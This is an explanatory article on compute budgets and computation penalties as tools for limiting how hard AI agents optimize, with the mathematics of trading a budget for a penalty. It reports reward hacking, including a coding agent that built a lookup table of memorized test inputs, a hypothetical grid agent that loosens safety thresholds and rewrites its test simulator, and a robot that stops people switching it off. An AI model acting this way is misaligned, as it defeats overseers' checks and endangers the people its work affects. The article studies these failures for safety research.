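# Compute budgets and computation penalties in agent objectives

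## What limiting an agent's computation is meant to achieve

Compute budgets and computation penalties are two ways to restrict how much computation an artificial agent uses in pursuing its goal. A budget sets an upper limit, while a penalty sets no limit but counts each unit of computation against the agent. Computation takes money and time, so engineers have a reason to ration it. AI safety researchers have a different reason to limit it, since an agent that searches less hard for the best way to reach its goal may also be less likely to find a harmful one.

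### Expected utility and maximizers

The worry starts from expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or how to pursue a goal well. The theory requires a utility function, which gives every possible consequence a number, higher for better, and a probability function, which gives a number between 0 and 1 to each way things might turn out. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible consequences, each multiplied by its probability.

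A maximizer is an agent that picks the available option with the highest expected utility. Suppose it must choose between two couriers to deliver a parcel worth 10 if it arrives today, 4 if it arrives tomorrow and 0 if it never arrives. Hiring the first, who delivers today with probability 0.7 and otherwise tomorrow, has an expected utility of 8.2. The second delivers today with probability 0.8 but otherwise loses the parcel, for an expected utility of 8, so the maximizer hires the first courier.

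In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) illustrates a maximizing agent with the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse sets to filling a cauldron. In Soares's version, Mickey writes a function that scores outcomes by whether the cauldron is full, and a program that searches possible actions, predicts each one's score, and outputs one that scores high. Soares calls the last step "sorta-argmax" ("argmax" is the mathematical name for the input that makes a function largest), because the program has no time to examine every action. Any real maximizer therefore already works under some limit on computation, but that limit does not stop Mickey's broom from flooding the room.

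### Why hard pursuit magnifies a small flaw

Mickey's scoring function leaves out most of what he cares about, such as a dry floor. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, a system that optimizes it will often push the others to extreme values. This happens because a thorough search reaches unusual plans, and the highest-scoring of these often score well by sacrificing something the function leaves out. A casual search turns up ordinary plans, which leave the floor about as dry as floors usually are.

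Language models offer a way to measure the effect. Developers commonly train a reward model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, then adjust the language model to score well on it. The reward model is a proxy, a stand-in for what people really prefer. In 2023 Gao and colleagues ran this procedure with a fixed model in the place of the human judges, so that they could read off the "true" score at every stage. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, summarize the result: true performance first rises with the square root of the model's divergence from its starting point, and beyond a certain divergence it stalls or falls. (Divergence here is a statistical measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has moved.)

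Aouad and colleagues then ask how far the optimization should go, given how much the designer has told the proxy. In their model the true gain can never exceed

σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the permitted divergence, M the number of human comparisons behind the proxy, p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ the spread in the answers' true quality. Once K passes the logarithm, more optimization cannot lift this ceiling, and it risks feeding on the proxy's errors. The logarithm grows slowly, too. Ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3. The derivation idealizes heavily (it treats the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a bell curve), but the same shape fitted their experiments with real reward models closely. It carries over to computation only by analogy, since a model can use a great deal of computation and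 still stay close to where it began.

Stronger optimization does not make every flaw in a proxy worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that an inaccurate proxy need not cause any decline in true reward, using the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same constant and so still ranks them correctly. The damage comes from errors that favor the behavior optimization selects. For several common ways of selecting answers, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that expected true reward changes direction at most once as optimization strengthens. The paper calls a point where it turns from rising to falling a "hacking threshold". The name refers to reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy by means that defeat its purpose.

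*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not tests that combined the features as a real user would. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many failed a large share of the hidden ones. One agent built a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of memorized test inputs. Letting the agents search for longer did not close the gap between the two scores, and in the worst cases often widened it. The gap is an imprecise measure of cheating, because it also includes honest failures to make the features work together.

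*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) applies the argument to an extreme case, a superintelligent coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The agent is scored on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and rewrites the simulator to keep the tests passing. An agent acting at random would not do this, because it would struggle to get even one change accepted.

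Marklund and colleagues' main theorem shows that the information a designer must supply to make a fully capable maximizer safe grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by roughly the number of safe outcomes the agent needs on its list. The list must be long because most of the outcomes on it will turn out to be unattainable. For the coding agent, they estimate the requirement at millions or billions of terabytes. The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, which is far from how people's preferences work. A second version lets the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes, and they argue that the requirement is still prohibitive.

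A more encouraging theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, is that even when the designer can convey very little, there is some proxy and some degree of restraint with which the agent does better than it could without any information. The proof establishes that these exist but gives no method for finding the right degree of restraint. Too much restraint loses the value that the designer built the agent to produce.

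### Painting one car pink

Much research responds to these problems by trying to write better goals. Another response is to build an agent that does not try so hard to achieve its goal. In Arbital's *Mild optimization*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of an advanced AI whose user asks it to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints one car pink and stops, rather than filling galaxies with pink cars to raise its score by a tiny amount.

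Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues stated the problem more fully in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. They ask for systems that achieve their goals pretty well, with pretty high probability, using plans that are clever enough but not as clever as possible. They call it an open problem to develop formal models of systems that "try as hard as necessary but no harder".

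A goal with a ceiling may not be enough to make an agent stop, even when it appears to be. Suppose the utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, so the agent seems to have no reason to continue.

An agent whose goal is to make at least one car pink has a reason to keep acting after it has painted one, because it is never certain that it has succeeded. The paint may peel, or the camera may be faulty. If utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, expected utility is the probability of success, so a plan with a 0.9999 chance ranks above one with a 0.999 chance. A maximizer would therefore turn all reachable matter into pink cars if doing so made it even slightly more probable that at least one car is pink. Arbital gives the general condition that if for every prospect there is a slightly better one that takes one more unit of energy, the agent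 will use all available energy.

The same thing happens with other goals that look modest. Taylor and colleagues describe a system with instructions to make only 1,000 paperclips, which throws every resource it has into confirming that it made 1,000 and that its sensors are in order. In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a robot has a 99.9% chance of making a sandwich if it just walks over and makes one. It could push that toward 99.9999% by preventing people from switching it off. Even a penalty on side effects does not escape, since an agent can pursue a minimal footprint to extremes as well. (An agent that accepts any plan above a fixed threshold, a "satisficer", no longer has to chase the last decimal place, but nothing stops it from picking an extreme plan; a later section takes this up.)

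### Computation as the thing to limit

Those last decimal places take work to find. It is easy to think of painting a car, but finding a scheme that guards the paint against every conceivable accident takes a long search. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, gives the intuition behind limited optimization in general, which is that discovering a reward hack takes more optimization pressure than discovering the behavior the designer wanted. If that is right, a limit in the correct place rules out the hacks and leaves the useful plans. The paper also notes that most such approaches remain untested in frontier systems.

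Computation is also easier to measure than optimization. Taylor and colleagues remark that nobody knows how to penalize a system for "optimizing too hard", because nobody has a clear measure of optimization. Computation can be counted in units such as processor operations, seconds, or the tokens (word fragments) that a language model writes. Designers can therefore use it as a proxy for optimization, to the extent that the two are correlated.

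People already limit optimization in this rough way, and Taylor and colleagues give two cases. The first is early stopping in machine learning. Training repeatedly adjusts a model to fit a set of examples, using accuracy on those examples as a proxy for accuracy on new data. Early adjustments tend to capture patterns that also hold elsewhere, but later ones increasingly fit quirks of those particular examples, and the model gets worse on new data. Engineers therefore stop training before the model fits the examples as closely as it could.

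The other case is the computer opponent in a game such as chess. At full strength it would easily beat nearly every human player, which is no fun for them, so developers restrict its search depth, the number of moves it looks ahead. They want an opponent that challenges the player, but not too much. Limiting the search roughly achieves this goal without requiring developers to specify it, which would be very hard.

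Both restrictions on computation have a simple general form. Write U for the expected utility of an option and C for the computation it takes. Under a **compute budget** B, the agent chooses the best option among those it can afford:

maximize U subject to C ≤ B

Under a **computation penalty**, every option is open, but the agent pays for what it uses:

maximize U − λC

Here λ is the utility penalty per unit of computation. Suppose a simple plan for painting the car takes 10 units and succeeds with probability 0.99, while an elaborate one takes 1,000 units and succeeds with probability 0.999. A budget of 100 units rules out the elaborate plan. A penalty of 0.0001 per unit also favors the simple plan, which is then worth 0.989, compared with 0.899 for the elaborate one. If the penalty is only 0.000001 per unit, the elaborate plan is worth more, at 0.998 compared with about 0.990.

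Work on reward models limits divergence in the same two ways. Aouad and colleagues maximize proxy reward within a divergence budget, and Marklund and colleagues subtract the divergence from the reward. (Marklund's formula multiplies the reward by λ, so a larger λ means more pressure, the reverse of the convention above.) With computation, it is also hard to decide what belongs in C, because an agent may hand work to other machines whose computation nobody counts.

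### Mild or merely weak

A chess program that looks three moves ahead is weaker than one that looks ten moves ahead, but both choose the highest-scoring move they can find. If the first program is allowed to search as deeply as the second, it will play strongly too.

Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that many AI systems were mild "simply due to their lack of resources and capabilities", and that designers could rely on this less and less as the systems improved. A mild agent, unlike one that is merely weak, stops at a good-enough result even when it has the means to go further. They suggest research on a penalty for displays of intelligence that would lead a system to reach its goal quickly and with little waste, rather than just make it act less intelligently. They allow that a designer might reduce a system's capabilities until it could manage only good-enough results, but this would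 be safe only if the system would not acquire more resources when it had the chance and then start maximizing in earnest.

Even while an agent remains weak, its weakness is not a dependable protection. Zhao and colleagues found that less capable models had larger gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. Some of that difference must come from lack of skill, and comparing different models cannot show how a tighter compute limit would affect any one of them. But a table of memorized answers can be easier to produce than a working compiler, and when the hack is easier, less search may well favor it. Arbital's pink car example raises the same concern, since a plan that took little effort to find might still fill galaxies with pink cars.

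Limiting an agent's computation can make it weak, but it is harder to tell whether the limit can make it mild, because a weak agent and a mild agent may behave identically while the limit holds. For example, both may paint one car pink and then stop.

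## Translating a budget into a penalty and back

An agent under a computation penalty often makes the same choice it would make under a compute budget, as long as the penalty per unit of computation is set to match the budget's limit. This is true even though the penalty applies to all computation, while the budget only rules out computation beyond the limit.

We can match a compute budget to a penalty with a Lagrange multiplier, a number that turns a limit on some quantity into a penalty for each unit of it. A small search problem that can be solved exactly shows how this works.

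### An agent that pays for each plan it considers

Suppose an agent starts with one plan, doing nothing, which is worth 0. It can draw new plans one at a time. Each new plan's value is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and each draw incurs a penalty c. The agent may stop at any time and carry out the best plan it has found. It knows all of this in advance and maximizes the expected value of that plan minus the total penalty for its draws. A draw is the unit of computation here, so c corresponds to λ, the penalty per unit.

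This is an old problem in optimal stopping theory. *Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on such problems, presents it as the sale of a house in which the seller pays c for every offer. In AI safety, the same problem models an agent that is penalized for its computation.

To see when the agent should stop, let u be the value of the best plan it has found so far. The next draw beats u with probability 1 − u. When it does, the improvement is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 − u, so it averages half of that. The expected gain from one more draw is therefore

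(1 − u) · (1 − u)/2 = (1 − u)²/2

The draw is worth paying for when this is more than c, which is the case when u is below

1 − √(2c)

So the agent keeps searching until it has a plan worth at least 1 − √(2c). If c is 0.005, the threshold is 0.9. An agent whose best plan is worth 0.8 can expect to gain 0.02 from another draw, which is four times c, so it should go on. With a plan worth 0.95, it can expect to gain only 0.00125, a quarter of c, so it should stop.

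The agent needs to consider only the next draw when deciding whether to stop. It always keeps the best plan it has found, so the expected gain from another draw never grows as the search goes on. Once that gain is smaller than the penalty for a draw, further draws are not worthwhile, however many the agent makes. In some other problems, several more steps can be worthwhile even when a single step is not.

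*Applications. Markov Models* derives the same threshold in another way. If a seller cannot go back to a refused offer, then refusing one leaves the seller in the same position as at the start, except for the money already spent. The seller should therefore accept any offer that is at least as good as what a new search would bring on average, net of its costs, so the threshold is also the expected net payoff of the whole search. Letting the seller return to earlier offers changes nothing, because a seller who follows the rule has no earlier offer worth returning to.

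It is also possible to calculate how long the agent searches and what it finds. A draw clears the threshold with probability √(2c), so the agent needs 1/√(2c) draws on average, just as it takes six throws on average to roll a six. Call this average m. The plan it accepts is equally likely to have any value between the threshold and 1, so its average value lies halfway between them, at 1 − √(2c)/2. In terms of m, that is

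1 − 1/(2m)

With a penalty of 0.005 per draw, the agent on average makes 10 draws and ends up with a plan worth 0.95. Subtracting the average total penalty of 0.05 leaves 0.90, which again equals the threshold.

### From a penalty to a budget

Suppose a designer asks for the best search method that uses no more than 10 draws on average, so individual runs may use more. The penalized agent already uses that method, even though nobody gave it a budget.

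To see why, suppose another method also averages 10 draws or fewer but finds plans worth more than 0.95 on average. With a penalty of 0.005 per draw, its average penalty is at most 0.05, so its average net payoff is more than 0.90. But 0.90 is the most that any method can achieve with that penalty, so no such method exists.

Hugh Everett published the general result in 1963, in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*. Let x* be an option that maximizes U − λC, where λ is zero or positive, and let x be any option that uses no more computation than x* does. Since x* has the highest net value of all the options,

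U(x*) − λC(x*) ≥ U(x) − λC(x)

Moving the computation terms to one side gives

U(x*) − U(x) ≥ λ[C(x*) − C(x)]

The bracket on the right cannot be negative, because x uses no more computation than x*. The left-hand side therefore cannot be negative either, so x* has at least as much utility as x. Whatever an agent chooses under a penalty is therefore also the best choice under a budget equal to the computation that choice uses.

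The proof works for any set of options and any utility and computation functions on it, as Everett's abstract points out. There may be only two options, or returns to computation may vary erratically. A designer can also limit several things at once, such as processor time and memory, by giving each its own penalty rate. However, *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (Brooks and Geoffrion, 1966) notes that the proof needs a best option to exist at the chosen rate. In the search problem, there is no best option when draws carry no penalty, because for every way of searching that eventually stops, there is a slightly better one that goes on a little longer.

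The theorem guarantees a matching budget, but the designer does not choose it. An agent penalized 0.005 per draw searches as well as any agent can with an average of 10 draws, but it will still average 10 even if the designer would have accepted 20. An agent with an average budget of 20 would use all of it and find plans worth 0.975.

The penalized agent's behavior does reveal something about other budgets, however. Take any option x that keeps within a budget B. Its utility is its net value plus what it pays for computation. The first of these is at most the highest net value available, and the second is at most λB. So

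best utility within B ≤ highest value of U − λC, plus λB

*Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization*, a textbook appendix, derives this bound and defines the "dual problem" as finding the penalty that makes it as tight as possible. For the agent penalized 0.005 per draw, the bound for a budget of 12 draws is 0.90 + 0.06 = 0.96, and the true value is about 0.958. For 20 draws, the bound is 1.00 and the true value is 0.975. Observing an agent at one penalty therefore gives a designer a fair idea of what it could achieve with a slightly larger budget, but a less precise idea for a much larger one.

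### From a budget to a penalty

A designer more often starts with the budget and wants a penalty per unit of computation that will produce the same behavior. Whether such a penalty exists depends on the trade-off curve V(b), which gives the best expected utility attainable with a computation budget of b.

Everett's theorem supplies this curve for the search problem. Every price from just above 0 up to 0.5 produces an agent that is the best searcher for its own average number of draws, so for budgets of one draw or more

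V(m) = 1 − 1/(2m)

The curve always rises, but more and more slowly. Going from one draw to two raises the average value of the chosen plan by 0.25, while going from 10 to 11 raises it by about 0.0045. Such a curve is concave, meaning each additional unit of computation adds no more than the one before.

Concavity matters because it affects which options a penalized agent can choose. On a graph with computation on the horizontal axis and utility on the vertical axis, each option is a point, and options with the same net value U − λC lie on a straight line with slope λ. Higher lines have higher net value, so the agent chooses an option on the highest line that contains one. A penalty can therefore produce the best choice for a budget B only if some line through that point on the curve has no part of the curve above it. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* gives this as the exact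 condition for the method to work.

On a concave curve, such a line exists. It is the tangent, the line that just grazes the curve at B. Let λ be its slope. Since the curve never rises above it,

V(b) ≤ V(B) + λ(b − B) for every b

Now take any option x, and let b be the computation it uses. Its utility is at most V(b), by the definition of the curve. Putting this into the inequality and subtracting λb from both sides gives

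U(x) − λC(x) ≤ V(B) − λB

The right-hand side is the net value of the best option that uses exactly B. No option has a higher net value, so an agent that pays λ per unit can do no better than to choose what the budgeted agent chooses. (If the best option leaves part of the budget over, the right price is zero, for reasons that come up below.)

In the search problem, the tangent at a budget of 10 draws is the line 0.90 + 0.005m. At two draws the line is at 0.91 and the curve at 0.75. At 100 draws the line is at 1.40 and the curve at 0.995. They meet only at 10 draws, so an agent penalized 0.005 per draw, the slope of the line, will make exactly 10 draws on average.

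A small exception occurs at the edge of the graph, when no option uses less than the budget. The only line that touches the curve there may be vertical, which would correspond to an infinite penalty per unit of computation. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* rules this out with Slater's condition, which here requires at least one option to use less than the budget. An agent that is free to do nothing easily meets this condition.

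Some conditions guarantee that the trade-off curve is concave, which saves the work of drawing all of it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, state a standard set for problems that minimize a loss. Translated to an agent that maximizes utility, they require that any blend of two options must itself be an option, be worth at least the same blend of their utilities, and use no more than the same blend of their computation. An agent that divides its time smoothly among tasks with diminishing returns may meet these conditions, but one that has to choose between two unrelated programs will not, since there may be no way to blend them.

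Brooks and Geoffrion suggest a way around this for an agent that can choose between programs by lottery. If it runs one program 30% of the time and another 70%, its average utility and average computation give a point on the straight line between the two programs. Enough such lotteries fill in every dip in the curve. This works only when the budget limits average computation, because the larger program still uses just as much computation whenever it is chosen.

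Without concavity, the translation can fail. Everett called his method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is correct, though he admitted that it may not find one. A letter to the same journal, *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”*, disputed the description because in some simple non-concave cases there appeared to be no way to combine the solutions for different penalty rates into even a rough answer.

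Even on a concave curve, a penalty matches the budget only if the designer has the right λ, and Ramirez and colleagues note that this value is rarely known. Where the curve is straight, as it is at the lower end of the search problem, even the right λ may not hold the agent to a particular budget. An agent with an average budget of half a draw can do no better than toss a coin and draw once if it comes up heads, which gives an average value of 0.25. The curve between zero draws and one is therefore a straight line with a slope of 0.5. If the penalty is exactly 0.5 per draw, the agent is indifferent among all average budgets from zero to one draw, so it has no reason to keep to half a draw. With a slightly lower penalty it will always draw at least once, and with a slightly higher one it will never draw.

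### The multiplier as a price

The slope of the trade-off curve at B is the utility that one more unit of computation would add. It is also the penalty per unit, λ, that makes a penalized agent use exactly B. If λ were lower than the slope, one more unit would add more utility than the penalty takes away, so the agent would use more than B. If λ were higher, the last unit would add less than its penalty, so the agent would use less.

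This number is the Lagrange multiplier of the budget. Osborne's *Mathematical methods for economic theory* states the general rule that the multiplier equals the rate at which the best attainable value rises as the limit is relaxed, and that economists call it a shadow price when the limit is on a resource. The lecture notes *Convex and Linear Optimization* give the example of a firm with a fixed stock of raw materials. The shadow price of one material is the most the firm would pay for another unit of it, because that is how much profit the unit would add. The material has a shadow price even if nobody sells it, just as a computation budget has one even though the agent's objective includes no penalty for computation.

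In the search problem the two numbers do agree. The slope of 1 − 1/(2m) is 1/(2m²). Since the agent that pays c per draw averages m = 1/√(2c) draws, 2m² equals 1/c, and the slope is exactly c. To get an average of m draws, a designer can therefore set a price of 1/(2m²). Three examples show how the figures fit together:

| Cost per draw (c) | Stopping threshold | Average draws (m) | Average value of chosen plan | Average cost of search | Net payoff |
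|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.99 |

To make the agent search 10 times as long, the designer has to cut the penalty per draw to a hundredth, so the agent's total penalty falls to a tenth. In each row, the average total penalty equals the average amount by which the agent's plan falls short of 1, since both are 1/(2m).

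Above a price of 0.5, the agent never searches at all. Its default plan is worth 0 and an average draw is worth 0.5, so even the first draw costs more than it can be expected to bring. The agent does nothing and has a payoff of 0. (*Applications. Markov Models* obliges the seller to take at least one offer, so above 0.5 the seller makes an expected loss instead.)

These budgets are averages, and the number of draws varies a lot from run to run. With a penalty of 0.005 per draw, about one run in 24 takes more than 30 draws. A hard limit on every run would require a different search method.

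A single computation penalty also divides a budget among several tasks. Everett's abstract recommends the method particularly for sharing limited resources among independent activities. Suppose the agent has two search problems, with plans worth up to 4 in the first and up to 1 in the second. At a penalty of 0.005 per draw, it makes 20 draws on average for the first and 10 for the second, and the two chosen plans are worth 4.85 together. By Everett's theorem, this is the best possible use of 30 draws. Splitting them equally would give about 4.83. The agent only has to check each draw against the penalty, so it never has to compare the two tasks.

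### When the budget does not bind

A budget larger than the agent can use has a multiplier of zero. Suppose that only 50 plans exist and the agent never draws the same one twice. It can use at most 50 draws, so a budget of 60 leaves at least 10 unused, and a budget of 61 would be no better. The trade-off curve is flat at that point, so the shadow price is zero. Similarly, the firm with raw materials would pay nothing for an extra ton of steel if it already had more than it could use.

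Mathematicians call this complementary slackness. Either the agent uses the whole budget or the multiplier is zero, which makes the product

λ(B − C)

equal to zero in both cases. Everett's original test for a solution required the agent to use exactly the full amount of every limited resource. Brooks and Geoffrion showed that this was stricter than necessary, since where the multiplier is zero it is enough for the agent to stay within the limit.

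If the curve is concave, a budget that the agent does not use up has no effect on its choice. Once a concave curve becomes flat, it cannot rise again, so the option the agent prefers within its budget is the best one available at any level of computation.

By contrast, the agent that wants at least one pink car can always use more computation to make its success a little more certain, so its curve may never become quite flat. In that case every finite budget binds and has a multiplier above zero, though perhaps a tiny one. The same is true of the search problem with an endless supply of plans, where another draw is still worth about 0.00005 at 100 draws.

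### When a computation is worth doing

Before each draw, the searching agent in the first part of the example compares the expected gain from the draw with the penalty for it. Repeating this comparison leads the agent to the point on the trade-off curve where the slope equals c, without it needing any information about trade-off curves.

This way of deciding is the central idea of rational metareasoning, which studies how an agent should reason about its own reasoning. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, a 1989 paper by Eric Horvitz and colleagues, made the expected value of computation basic to how an agent chooses among inference methods. The agent estimates how much a computation would improve its decision, subtracts a penalty for the time and other resources it would use, and goes ahead if the result is positive. The paper applied this approach in a high-stakes medical domain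 to control how much effort a program put into a problem before acting or moving on to another. In such a domain, delay can count against further computation because a more accurate diagnosis may come too late to help the patient.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a similar approach in their book *Do the Right Thing*. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarizes two kinds of computation that the approach rules out: computation that takes more time than the gain is worth, and computation that cannot change what the agent does. In the search problem, an agent with a plan worth 0.95 should stop when the penalty is 0.005 per draw, because the likely gain is too small. An agent with a plan worth exactly 1 should stop even if the penalty is close to zero, because no new plan could change its choice.

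That second point also explains where the expected gain comes from. If the agent already has a plan worth 0.8, four draws in five turn up nothing better and leave its decision unchanged, so all of the expected gain comes from the one in five that turns up a better plan. Thinking justifies a penalty only to the extent that it may improve the agent's decision.

Real agents cannot apply this rule so easily. The searching agent knows the exact distribution of plan values and finds its threshold without using any computation. A real agent has to use computation to estimate what further computation would be worth, and it may also have to decide how much to use on that estimate. Its total time includes acting, deciding how to think, and dividing its effort between the two. A complete solution could take more time than it saved, so practical systems rely on approximations.

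Looking only one step ahead can also be a mistake. It is safe in the search problem because the gains only shrink. But the first half of a proof may be useless without the second, and an agent that weighed each half separately against its penalty would never begin. The proof's trade-off curve would be flat at first and then rise, so it would not be concave, and a penalty per unit of computation could not reproduce every budget either.

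### Why the agent settles for a good-enough plan

The searching agent's behavior looks mild. At a penalty of 0.005, it accepts the first plan worth at least 0.9 and stops searching, although it knows that better plans exist. A satisficer with a fixed threshold of 0.9 would behave the same way.

The agent sometimes accepts an extreme plan. The plan it accepts is equally likely to have any value from 0.9 to 1, so in one run out of 10 it is worth more than 0.99, which puts it in the top 1% of all plans. With a penalty of 0.125, this happens in one run out of 50. With a penalty of 0.00005, it happens in every run, because the agent rejects any plan worth less than 0.99.

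The threshold also depends on how much is at stake. Suppose every plan becomes 100 times as valuable while the penalty per draw stays at 0.005. Relative to the value of the plans, the penalty falls to 0.00005, so the agent makes 100 draws instead of 10 and rejects 99 of every 100 plans, even though its goal, penalty and way of choosing haven't changed. A satisficer would keep the threshold its designer gave it, but this agent's threshold changes because it maximizes the value of its plan minus the total penalty for finding it. It accepts a plan only when the expected gain from looking for a better one is smaller than the penalty for looking.

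## Cases in which no penalty reproduces the budget

By Everett's theorem, any option an agent chooses under a penalty is also the best choice under some budget. But for some budgets, no penalty per unit of computation leads the agent to the option it would choose under the budget, so replacing such a budget with a penalty changes the agent's behavior. A designer considering the replacement should first check how utility grows with computation and whether the budget applies to every run or only to the average.

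### Returns that come late

Suppose an agent has to repair a faulty program and has three options. It can leave the program alone, which takes no computation and is worth 0. It can hide the symptoms with a patch, which takes 4 units and is worth 0.3. Or it can trace the fault to its source and fix it, which takes 10 units and is worth 1. With a budget of 4 units, the agent writes the patch, because that is the most valuable option that fits.

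Under a penalty, the agent compares net values instead. At three different prices per unit of computation, these are:

| Option | Computation | Utility | Net value at 0.05 | Net value at 0.1 | Net value at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch | 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Full repair | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

No penalty makes the patch the best option, because it beats doing nothing only if the penalty is below 0.075 and beats the full repair only if the penalty is above about 0.117. The agent makes the full repair when the penalty is below 0.1 and does nothing when it is above 0.1. At exactly 0.1 those two options tie, and both are better than the patch.

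This happens because the later units of computation bring larger returns. The first 4 units bring 0.075 each, while the next 6 bring about 0.117 each. An agent that finds the first 4 units worth the penalty will therefore find the next 6 even more worthwhile. If the patch were worth 0.5, the first 4 units would bring 0.125 each and the next 6 about 0.083 each, and the agent would choose the patch under any per-unit penalty between those two figures.

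A designer who adjusts the penalty by trial and error will find that the agent does nothing at 0.101 per unit and uses 10 units at 0.099, which is two and a half times what the designer intended. The agent's behavior can also jump while the penalty stays fixed. If every repair becomes twice as valuable, the threshold below which the agent works rises from 0.1 to 0.2. An agent that was idle under a penalty of 0.15 then starts making full repairs, while an agent with a budget of 4 units continues to write patches.

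### Which budgets a penalty can reach

The concave envelope of the trade-off curve shows which budgets have this problem. The envelope is the lowest concave curve that never passes below the trade-off curve. It has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the top, so it runs straight across any dips. A penalty can select the best option for a budget only if the trade-off curve touches the envelope at that budget. In the repair example, the envelope runs straight from doing nothing to the full repair, and its height at 4 units is 0.4. The patch is worth only 0.3, so no penalty can select it.

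Ramirez and colleagues give the same result for problems that minimize a loss, where the string runs underneath the curve and traces its convex envelope. Their three propositions cover both the case in which a penalty reproduces the budget and the case in which none does.

Their first proposition covers convex problems, which meet the blending conditions described earlier. It assumes that a multiplier exists and that the best option under a limit is not at the edge of the range of options. That option then also minimizes the loss plus a penalty set at the multiplier. The slope of the penalized loss is zero there, because the gain from using slightly more of the limited resource equals the penalty for it. A convex function has zero slope only at its lowest point, so no other option has a lower penalized loss.

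The other two propositions concern an example in which this argument breaks down. An agent chooses a number x between 0 and π/2, which we can think of as its effort. Its loss is cos x and its computation is sin x, so as effort rises, the loss falls from 1 to 0 and computation rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent has a budget ε somewhere between 0 and 1. Proposition 2 shows that it should use the whole budget, which gives

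loss = √(1 − ε²) and multiplier = ε/√(1 − ε²)

For a budget of 0.6, the loss is 0.8 and the multiplier is 0.75.

Proposition 3 replaces the budget with a penalty of c per unit, so that the agent minimizes

cos x + c sin x

The agent uses the full unit of computation if c is below 1 and none if c is above 1. If c is exactly 1, both extremes are equally good and any amount between them is worse. So no penalty can reproduce a budget between zero and the maximum, whereas in the repair example penalties failed to reproduce only one option.

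Even a penalty set to the correct multiplier does not reproduce the budget. With a budget of 0.6, the agent's best choice has a loss of 0.8. Under a penalty of 0.75 per unit, the penalized loss of that choice is 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25, compared with 1 for no effort and 0.75 for full effort. The slope of the penalized loss is zero at that choice, as in the convex case, but here the choice has the highest penalized loss of any option instead of the lowest.

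It is hard to find out in advance whether a curve has a dip. Ramirez and colleagues point out that the designer would need to know the curve around the budget, which means solving the budgeted problem first. If there are only a few options, the designer can list them. Otherwise, trying a range of penalty rates gives a partial check. If a tiny cut in the rate moves the agent's computation from below the budget to above it, the curve between those two points may dip below the straight line joining them or lie along it. In both cases, no single penalty rate will reliably hold the agent to the budget.

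A designer can get around a dip by penalizing only computation beyond the limit. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism. In the repair example, the full repair exceeds the limit of 4 units by 6, so any penalty above about 0.117 per excess unit makes the patch the best option. The designer has to write the limit into the objective, so this is a budget with a penalty for exceeding it rather than a plain computation penalty.

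Liu, Zhao and colleagues (*LACONIC*, 2026) use such a penalty to train language models to give shorter answers. When they penalized the whole length of an answer, the model drifted toward extremely short answers, because it always gained by cutting more, even when well within its budget. They switched to a penalty that stays at zero up to the budget and then rises.

Another way is to adjust the multiplier during training, raising it when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent stays below it. In the cosine example, simple adjustments either made the agent oscillate or left it stuck at one extreme. When Ramirez and colleagues damped the adjustments, the agent settled on the right option at every budget they tried. Damping has the same effect as adding a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. If that penalty is large enough, the right option changes from a local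 maximum of the function being minimized to a local minimum.

### When only the average counts

Now suppose the budget of 4 units applies to the average over many repairs. The patch is no longer the best choice. The agent can make a full repair 40% of the time and do nothing otherwise, which uses 4 units on average and has an average value of 0.4. Writing a patch every time is worth only 0.3. Brooks and Geoffrion use this kind of lottery to fill in the dips in the curve.

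An average budget is a poor substitute for a per-run budget when the designer limits computation for safety. The designer set the limit of 4 units to rule out a 10-unit search. Under an average budget, the agent carries out a 10-unit search in two runs out of five and does nothing in the other three. If harmful plans turn up only after 5 units of search, a per-run budget of 4 excludes all of them, but an average budget of 4 lets the agent find them in every run in which it searches.

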